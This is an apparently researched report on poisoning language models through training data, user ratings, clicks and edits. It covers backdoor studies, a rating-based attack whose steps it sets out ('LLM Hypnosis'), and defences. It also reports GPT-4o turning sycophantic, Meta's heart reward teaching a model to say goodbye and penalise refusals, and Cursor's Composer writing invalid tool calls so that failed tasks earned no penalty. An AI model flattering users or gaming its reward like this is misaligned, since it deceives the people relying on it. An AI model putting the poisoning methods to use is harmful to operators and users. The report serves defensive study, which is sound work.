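*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a short piece of a word). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

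The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of 50 after the trigger as a success, and with 250 documents the rises exceeded 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

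Fine-tuning, which is closer to what operators do with logs, gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the request contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch from English to German after a trigger, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. They estimate that the number an attacker needs in fine-tuning grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which rises by only about a quarter between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They warn that other formulas would also fit their data.

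A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't mean a training set is safe. In a set of a million conversations, a rate of 0.01% means 100 injected records, which is more than the German backdoor needed. Collecting more honest conversations would lower the rate without making such an attack much harder, and might even help the attacker by letting more accounts contribute.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger only low-stakes behaviours. Later training can also weaken them. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour substantially reduced its success, though not to zero. These examples directly addressed the unwanted behaviour by pairing German questions with English answers. An operator who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot choose examples so well.

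More complicated behaviours may also need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors that affect what an AI agent does, and tracks them through later training stages. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, the backdoor worked on 20% of tasks at the end of training, counting a task if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each result at these two lower poisoning rates comes from a single run.

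Attacks without a trigger are even weaker at low poisoning rates. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often a model prefers whichever of two entities the poisoned text favours. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens increased the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points respectively. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, left about 40% of the effect in that model but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. So an attacker who wants to change what every user sees still needs enough poisoned text to counteract the honest data.

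### Why dilution can fail

An attacker can use a trigger to keep honest records from diluting the effect of fake ones. Suppose the click-rate model has a second parameter, φ, which it adds to the log-odds only when the visitor's browser has a certain unusual name. Only the 20 fake records carry that name. The gradient of every honest record with respect to φ is therefore zero, so honest records cannot move φ.

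Suppose the training program goes through the data once, in batches of B records. Each fake record appears in one batch and moves φ by about η × 0.95/B. Twenty of them move it about 20 times as far, whether the rest of the data consists of a thousand honest records or a million. The extra honest records only make training longer. (This assumes that the operator keeps the same batch size and learning rate. It also ignores the fact that the gradients shrink as the model learns the trigger.)

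Real language models don't have a separate parameter for each unusual word, but training can build something similar. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses an artificial neuron simple enough to solve exactly. If its internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 must make the trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron can learn new features, it develops a detector for the trigger, which then needs to be only about three times stronger. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. In experiments with small image classifiers, networks that learn features also needed weaker triggers.

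Injected records shift the parameters further when their gradients point the same way. The sum of a thousand gradients of equal size is a thousand times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long (the square root of a thousand) if their directions are random. A thousand injected records that agree can therefore shift the parameters as far as a million legitimate records whose gradients point in random directions. Legitimate gradients aren't really random, but they nearly cancel when the model has already learned from similar data.

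*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measured gradients under eight backdoor attacks in a network with an extra shortcut branch alongside its normal one. At the start of training, the gradients in the two branches were about equal in size. For poisoned examples, the shortcut's gradients soon became more than 20 times as large as the normal branch's under one attack and more than 1,000 times as large under two others. For clean examples, the ratio stayed near 1. The paper attributes the difference to poisoned gradients being consistent and clean ones being diverse.

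The learning rate and the arrangement of the records also affect how many records an attacker needs. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the number of poisoned examples required for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses many examples in a single step. If so, an attacker gains more by spreading injected records over several weeks, which is also harder to spot, than by injecting the same number in a burst.

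Legitimate data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists and 100,000 similar ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps did not have this effect.

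Their explanation is that the poisoned records alone are ambiguous. In those records, the name and the number task always occur together, and training attributes the odd behaviour mainly to the task. Clean records show the task without the behaviour, so training attributes it to the name instead. In a simplified regression model, the fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

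L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how similar the clean records are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned records alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean records with q = 1 raises L to 0.76. With the same clean records but only 100 poisoned ones, L is 0.06, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned records, which was about 500 in the experiment with 100,000 clean lists.

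Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in several other settings, including a small image classifier, but not with every kind of clean data. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. This is a problem for operators who train on logs, because logs contain honest conversations about the same task. A suspicious batch that seems harmless when a model is trained on it alone could still be harmful when mixed with clean data. Dilution does help in some cases. The same paper cites earlier work on ratings in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a general backdoor.

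### Many updates, each of them small

An operator who trains on logs usually does so repeatedly, and each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so small shifts can add up. They can also fade. Souly and colleagues placed poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Whether an attacker has to keep injecting records depends on how much the later clean data affects the same behaviour.

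Pang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could also prepare a model for later damage. In this method, called accumulative poisoning, the attacker first uses a series of updates to make the model sensitive to a particular later batch, while keeping its accuracy within a normal range. Earlier attacks on continuously trained models tried to lower accuracy at every step, which a monitor could notice and stop. In the best-known result from the 2021 work, after 1,000 steps of preparation, a single step on a clean batch reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%.

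That number comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute gradients and send them to a central server, though it is often taken as a measure of what poisoned data can do. The simulated attacker altered the gradients directly, which someone who can only write log records can't do. When the researchers allowed changes only to the data, the largest one-step drop was about 12 points if every record in each preparatory batch was altered, and 2 to 6 points if a tenth were. The attacker also needed to know the model's current parameters. Testing each new checkpoint before deployment would catch a sudden collapse like this but might miss the preparation.

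Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on example answers and then apply preference tuning, which makes well-rated answers more likely. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned one or both stages so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning had no effect after clean preference tuning. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 0.5% in fine-tuning and 1% in preference tuning raised the rate to 100%.

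The percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals don't necessarily mean equal numbers of records. The fine-tuning part of the split attack, at 0.5% of 4,500 refusal examples, is about 22 records. The stronger evidence comes from another form of preference tuning, in which a separate reward model learns from the ratings and then scores the main model's answers. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the preference pairs. Poisoning both stages worked on the larger models but not on the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

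Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference tuning deactivates a backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it. This can lead to an error they call the single-attacker illusion, in which a developer tests each stage alone, sees no harm and wrongly concludes that the whole process is safe. The danger is greater when both stages draw on the same log, because one group of accounts could then supply both the conversations for fine-tuning and the ratings for preference tuning. However, when the researchers put a clean round of preference tuning between the two poisoned stages, it suppressed most of the earlier backdoor, and the later poison could not reactivate it.

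### Measuring what the updates add

In most of these experiments, the attacker supplied complete training examples. In test-time learning, a model updates some of its parameters on the inputs it receives while in use, which gives the attacker less control but much faster results. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison between a model that learns from hostile messages in this way and one that processes them without updating its parameters.

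The researchers built a chat service with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. After answering each message, the service trained the adapter to better predict that message's text, but did not train it on the model's replies. Each session had twelve messages. The first eleven led to updates, and the last was a harmful request that the model should refuse. The researchers then sent the same messages to the same model with updates turned off.

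They did this for 100 harmful behaviours and four open models, and used another language model to judge whether the final answer complied. In the table, success with ten answers means at least one of ten sampled answers complied.

| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, updates | Ten answers, no updates | Ten answers, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
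| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updating raised the attack's success rate by 13.00 percentage points with one answer and 22.25 points with ten. The messages often succeeded against the two Qwen models without updates, so parameter changes account for only part of the danger to those models. Updates more than doubled the ten-answer success rate for Llama and Gemma.

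Feng and colleagues explain the increase with the inner product from earlier in this section. If y is a harmful answer and φ stands for the adapter's parameters, then for a fixed conversation

log p_after(y) − log p_before(y) ≈ Σ ⟨Δφ_t, ∇ log p_before(y)⟩

The left side is the change in the log-probability of the answer y. On the right, Δφ_t is the update after message t, and the other factor is the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. The sum runs over the eleven updates. No single update has to raise the log-probability much, as long as most of them point partly in that direction.

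This implies that the text used for the updates should matter. To test this, the researchers had the model receive and answer the original messages as before, but the service updated the adapter on a harmless message on the same topic, a harmful message on a different topic, or an unrelated harmless instruction. All three replacements removed most of the increase. Success then differed from the sessions without updates by at most 8 points with one answer and 11 points with ten. Updating the adapter, regardless of the text used, was therefore not the main cause of the increase.

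In a further test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers gave the model only the final request, without the earlier messages. At least one of ten answers complied for 5% of the behaviours with the original adapter and for 35% with the adapter from the hostile session. Because the earlier messages were absent in both cases, the difference must have come from the parameters.

The service could have prevented these attacks by checking messages before learning from them. A screening model, Qwen3Guard, flagged all 100 message sequences before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. The paper doesn't report how often Qwen3Guard flags harmless sessions, which an operator would need to know before using it to end conversations automatically.

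Checking the parameters afterwards worked much less well. The researchers tried an existing detector that checks for a drop in perplexity across a fixed set of 100 harmful answers, which would suggest that the model had become more willing to give them. On Qwen3-8B it caught none of the 73 successful attacks. A version that examined each update separately flagged 80% of the hostile sessions but also 81% of the harmless ones. The detector was designed to detect a broad change, but the attack mostly affected the answer to one request.

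The models in this study were small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. The service discarded the adapter at the end of every session, so an attacker could affect only their own conversation. An operator who kept the adapters, or merged them into a model that everyone uses, would lose that protection. Even then, the damage might remain narrow. When the researchers tried each hostile adapter on the other 99 requests without any conversation, the model complied 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% before the updates.

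## Changing a model through user ratings

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote the text the model learned from. People who rate a chatbot's answers have less control, because the model writes the answers and they can only approve or disapprove. Small experiments suggest ratings can still change which statements a model prefers. Two large companies have also seen ratings change a chatbot with no attacker involved.

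### From a thumbs-up to a training example

The training job turns each logged rating into a triple (x, y, f), where x is the conversation before the rated answer, y is the answer, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a form of preference tuning that trains on these triples directly. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write its loss as

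L_KTO(θ) = average over the data of [1 − σ(f · β · (r_θ(x, y) − z₀(x)))]

r_θ(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

z₀(x) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

θ stands for the parameters in training, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those parameters gives answer y to conversation x. π_ref is the same probability under a fixed copy of the model from before training, so r_θ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers to x have moved from the copy's overall, and it serves as a baseline for r_θ. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the balance between fitting the ratings and staying close to the copy.

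At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so r_θ and z₀ are both zero and the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer, r_θ rises to 0.69. With β = 0.1, and ignoring z₀, the loss falls to 0.483. After a thumbs-down, f is negative, so the loss falls when the answer becomes less likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. An operator can get such pairs by showing answers side by side. The loss is

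L_DPO(θ) = −average over the data of log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

An operator can also train on ratings indirectly, through the kind of reward model described in the previous section. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Meta labelled an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so Meta oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of a million training examples.

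Oversampling gives dishonest ratings more influence over the model. If users heart 0.1% of messages, 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages. Someone who adds 500 dishonest hearts would control 0.0005% of the messages but 0.5% of the positive examples.

### Why ratings seemed safe

Hilel and colleagues give three reasons why developers considered training on ratings safe. Many honest users rate answers, so their ratings should outweigh one attacker's. Preference tuning seemed to change tone, style and safety behaviour while leaving a model's factual knowledge alone. And users of a web chatbot don't write the answers that enter the training set, so they can only reinforce what the model already produces. Earlier attacks on preference data mostly assumed an attacker who could write those answers, which takes access that ordinary users don't have.

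The last reason is the weakest, because users write the prompts even though they don't write the answers, and anyone can ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence. Banerjee and Aarne expect that poisoning a company's post-training data would usually take an insider, but they note, without testing it, that outsiders could repeatedly prompt a model to give the answers they want and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

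### A random choice and a thumbs-up

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is an ordinary user who gets the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. After a few hundred repetitions, the log contains a few hundred records in which the model wrote the false statement and a user approved it. Nothing in these records is forged, so checking signatures or matching each rating to a genuine answer won't expose them.

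The random choice looks like an odd detour, since the attacker could simply tell the model to give the false answer. The reason for it lies in the size of the update. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p, and let s be the log-odds of that answer. Early in KTO training, an upvote on the false answer moves s by an amount proportional to the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p. If the model is following an order, p is close to 1 and the upvote teaches it almost nothing, because the answer can hardly become more likely. If p is close to 0, an upvote would have a large effect, but the attacker would almost never see the false answer and so could not rate it. The average movement per conversation is therefore proportional to

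p · (1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. It is only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same effort by the attacker has about 25 times as much effect when the choice is evenly balanced. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the total without changing the best value of p.

All of this concerns the attacker's own conversation. The model may not treat the false statement as true when a stranger asks an ordinary question, and the experiments tested whether it does.

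### What the experiments found

Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Their main training sets contained 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for ratings from honest users. To test the trained model, they gave it a question with a true and a false answer and checked which answer it assigned a higher probability.

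On questions about invented entities, such as a jungle animal that doesn't exist, the model preferred the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% after. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's conversations also included the ordinary question, which presumably helped the model connect the two. In a comparison run, the researchers wrote the poisoned answers into the training set themselves, and the figure reached 97%. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it.

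The researchers also tested fake financial news, using four false headlines about the iPhone, the S&P 500, US interest rates and US unemployment. The model's preference for the false version rose from 34% to 80.7%. They attributed the high starting figure to the small model's tendency to make things up.

To see whether honest ratings would dilute the attack, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of clean ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 10,000 clean examples and no poison, the model preferred the false headline 32% of the time. The first version of the paper reports that 1,000 poisoned examples raised this to 73%, while the revised version reports 73% for only 100. If both figures are correct, the effect levelled off by 100 poisoned examples. That would fit the finding, described in the previous section,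 that some backdoors need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples.

The third target was computer code. The attacker upvoted programs that didn't check whether a secure web connection led to the right server, and downvoted programs that did. Of the 5,000 training examples, 40% were poisoned. The model's preference for the insecure version rose from at most 3% to 53%. When the model wrote freely, 60% of its answers contained insecure code.

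The training had little effect on the model's general ability. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, was 63.2% before training and stayed around 60% afterwards. An operator who relied on such tests would probably have released the poisoned model.

### Where the attack falls short

Most of the high figures come from the test with two answers, but people don't use chatbots that way. A model can rank a false statement above a true one and still almost never write it. If training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, it may become more likely than the true one, but a user would see it in only about one in a thousand responses.

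When Hilel and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the invented facts and fake news hardly appeared in the answers. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the rate was only 16%. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the answers and counted subtle influence as well as outright repetition, so the test wasn't especially strict. For this test, they had to train the model with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data because it tended to collapse under the original settings. The open-ended and two-answer results therefore come from models trained somewhat differently.

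The reason the insecure code did appear in open-ended answers is less clear. One plausible reason is that when a user asks for a program that connects to a website, the attack only has to change one setting in a program the model would write anyway, while a fake headline has to displace everything else the model might write about the Federal Reserve. If this is the reason, ratings are most dangerous where a small change to an otherwise normal answer is enough to cause harm.

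The training method also matters. In the revised version, the researchers repeated the basic experiments with DPO in place of KTO, matching the other settings as closely as they could. The two figures they report, 11% and 5%, are far below what KTO produced, although they call the results comparable. They demonstrated the attack on KTO but found at most a weak version of it on DPO. The KTO figures may therefore not apply to operators who train on pairs of answers, as in DPO.

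The dilution test also favoured the attacker. The researchers chose UltraFeedback as the clean data partly because Zephyr had already trained on it, so it should have little effect on the model's existing behaviour. The data was also unrelated to the attacker's topics. On a real service, other users would ask about the S&P 500 and downvote wrong answers, directly counteracting the false ratings. The attack probably works best on subjects that few people ask about, such as an invented animal, a small company or an obscure software library, because few users would downvote the false answers.

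The poisoned share was also large, at 10% in the main runs and 40% for code. The experiments covered a single model, two invented entities, four headlines and one coding flaw. No one tested a commercial pipeline, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would stop the attack. Hundreds of conversations in which a user asks for a random choice between two sentences would look strange to anyone who read them, but a company that selects its training data automatically may have nobody reading them. Limits on how much each account can contribute would force the attacker to open more accounts.

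### Ratings that moved a model without an attacker

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

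In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

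This is good evidence that ratings can contribute to a visible change in a production model, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment.

Meta's work with heart reactions comes closer to isolating the cause. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight of the reward for hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users. The results were as follows.

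| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to say goodbye, since users often add a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. According to the paper's introduction, training on hearts increased their use by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

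The reward for hearts also penalised some proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. The researchers tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this hardly helped. In the end they applied no major filtering, kept the adversarial examples in the training set, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. That reward can discourage dangerous answers, but probably not a false closing time.

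In both cases, the companies also used ratings to decide whether a model was good enough to release. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and the user test. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in heart reactions across ten earlier models, and they recommend it as one of several checks before a release. An attacker who had distorted the heart reactions would have distorted this check as well as the training.

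Since the episode, OpenAI has said that it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. These tests should catch a broad shift in tone but are unlikely to catch a false claim about one company, because nobody would think to test for it.

Neither case shows that an attacker could do the same. The pressure came from very large numbers of honest people who happened to share a preference, and an attacker who wanted to change a model's whole personality would have to match those numbers. The method in *LLM Hypnosis* needs only a few hundred ratings, but it targets a single claim.

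### How noisy honest feedback is

The case for training on feedback depends on users approving of good answers and objecting to bad ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) checked this in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. The study looked at users' written replies rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and annotated 109 conversations turn by turn. Feedback made up more than half of user messages later in a conversation, and most of it was negative.

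Positive feedback was rare and often misleading. Prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, because users tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request. In LMSYS, these prompts were also of the lowest quality, and many came from people trying to talk the model out of its safety rules. Training that simply rewards praised answers would teach the model to break those rules, even if none of these users intended to poison it.

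Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. On the fully annotated conversations, Liu and colleagues' automatic labeller found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on feedback labelled this way, with mixed results. Mistral improved on a set of short questions, from 3.09 to 3.88 or 5.08 depending on which collection supplied the feedback. Vicuna barely changed on those questions and got worse on a harder set, falling from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3.

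In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the fault lies largely in how researchers measure the benefit of feedback. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had models revise the criticised answers with and without seeing the feedback. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with the feedback and 26% without. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, another language model acting as judge preferred that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

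The evidence for the first half of this result is stronger for artificial errors than for real complaints. A model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was high on errors the researchers had planted (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only 0.24 on real conversations. The benefit from feedback is probably real, though, because the artificial errors showed it too.

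For a defender, the more worrying problem is that a strong model asked to screen feedback may misjudge whether a user's correction improves the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was 72% accurate as a judge on problems it couldn't fix without help, compared with 88% on those it could. Corrections are most valuable when they supply information the model lacks, which is also when the model is least able to detect a false one. For example, a model with no information about a library's new closing time can't tell whether a user's correction to it is true.

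The same study found that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to every user who asks the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Discarding personal feedback would improve the training data but wouldn't remove the attacker's contribution, because a false statement about the world looks like a correction that should apply to everyone.

Noise also gives an attacker cover. If honest users regularly praise bad answers and complain about good ones, a dishonest rating doesn't stand out.

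### Removing the most influential ratings

A recent defence limits the damage false ratings could do without the operator having to know which ones are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses up to K preferences in a DPO dataset, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one.

They study a simple class of models, called log-linear, in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, reversing a pair changes its gradient by

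β · v, where v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)

ψ(x, y) is the list of features that describes answer y to prompt x, so v measures how different the two answers are. The change doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. Reversing the pair again only changes the sign of v, so its length is the same whether or not an attacker has touched the label. The operator can therefore work out before training how much harm each pair could do if someone had reversed it.

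The defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect and trains on the rest. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove limits on how far the attacked model can end up from one trained on clean data. The limits hold whichever K pairs the attacker picks, assuming that training stays within a bounded region.

The test used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, 30% of them reversed. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, ordinary DPO produced a model at a distance of 0.155 from a cleanly trained one, measured with the same kind of divergence as in the KTO loss. Trim-K reduced this distance to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K to 0.064.

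Trimming helped much less against an attacker who chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target. In this case, the researchers combined trimming (Trim-K) with a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters. The distance was 0.118 with both and 0.130 with the penalty alone, a reduction of about 9%. This figure is the more relevant one because most realistic attackers have a target.

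The operator must also choose K without knowing how many ratings are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the defence discards honest ratings, starting with those where the two answers differ most, which may be the most informative ones. In the main experiment, trimming discarded 48,000 pairs. When the attacker controls a smaller share of the data, the defence can do more harm than it prevents. Yang and colleagues describe their 30% share as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice.

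The proofs don't cover large language models, whose features change during training, and the researchers have so far made only preliminary tests on small nonlinear models. They also assume an attacker who reverses preferences already in the dataset, whereas a user following the method in *LLM Hypnosis* adds new conversations and chooses what both answers say. Those answers may differ by a single word or number, which would give the pair a low score and leave it in the training set.

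## Clicks, edits and conversations as training signals

Few users rate answers, but all of them leave a record of their behaviour in the product's logs. A programmer keeps or deletes a suggested line, a shopper opens one product page after another, and a chatbot user rephrases a question after a bad answer. Operators can turn this behaviour into a reward signal, the number that reinforcement learning tries to raise. This gives them far more data than explicit ratings, and most of the people who produce it don't know they are judging anything.

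### From a keypress to a reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change a programmer will make and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

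0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, which moves the parameters in the direction

average of [reward × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model makes it. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

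Cursor generates the suggestion itself, so it can know what the model wrote, but it has to rely on the client to report whether the user accepted it. Suppose honest users see a suggestion 1,000 times and accept it 200 times, so that the model should learn to withhold it. With 67 fake acceptances, the recorded rate passes 25% and the model should learn to show it. If only 30 honest users have seen the suggestion, because it concerns a little-used library, and they accept it at the same rate, three fake acceptances are enough. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and what the model learns from other code would also affect the outcome, but an attacker still needs far fewer fake acceptances when few honest users have seen the suggestion.

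RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method in which the client has little to report. An editor plugin sends "accepted" if the user presses Tab, and "not accepted" if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. A user who is interrupted for ten seconds is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. RLinf had no real users, so it trained on scores from another language model, and its results don't show how the method handles interruptions or deliberately false feedback.

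### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, does longer jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described how it trains Composer on real use. In each cycle, software in the client first translates users' actions into signals. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and distil them into rewards. The training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes. Before deploying the new checkpoint, Cursor checks it for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench.

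Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps the data coming from the same model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. Delaying updates would mean training on older data, which Jackson and colleagues say would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users:

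| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, but they were measured in real work rather than on a benchmark. They are also averages, so a rare attack would barely change them.

Daily Dose of Data Science lists edits that users keep and messages that express dissatisfaction among the rewards as well. If that is right, a group of users who distorted these signals would distort both the training and the live comparison, as hearts given dishonestly would have at Meta. Cursor's offline tests don't have this weakness.

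Like Cursor, the coding-agent company Cognition trains this way. It says everything in its model's training run can be traced to the production environment or to feedback from real users.

### How Composer exploited the selection rules

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work, and no attacker was involved either time.

To call a tool, such as a command that reads a file, a model has to write a request in the right format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

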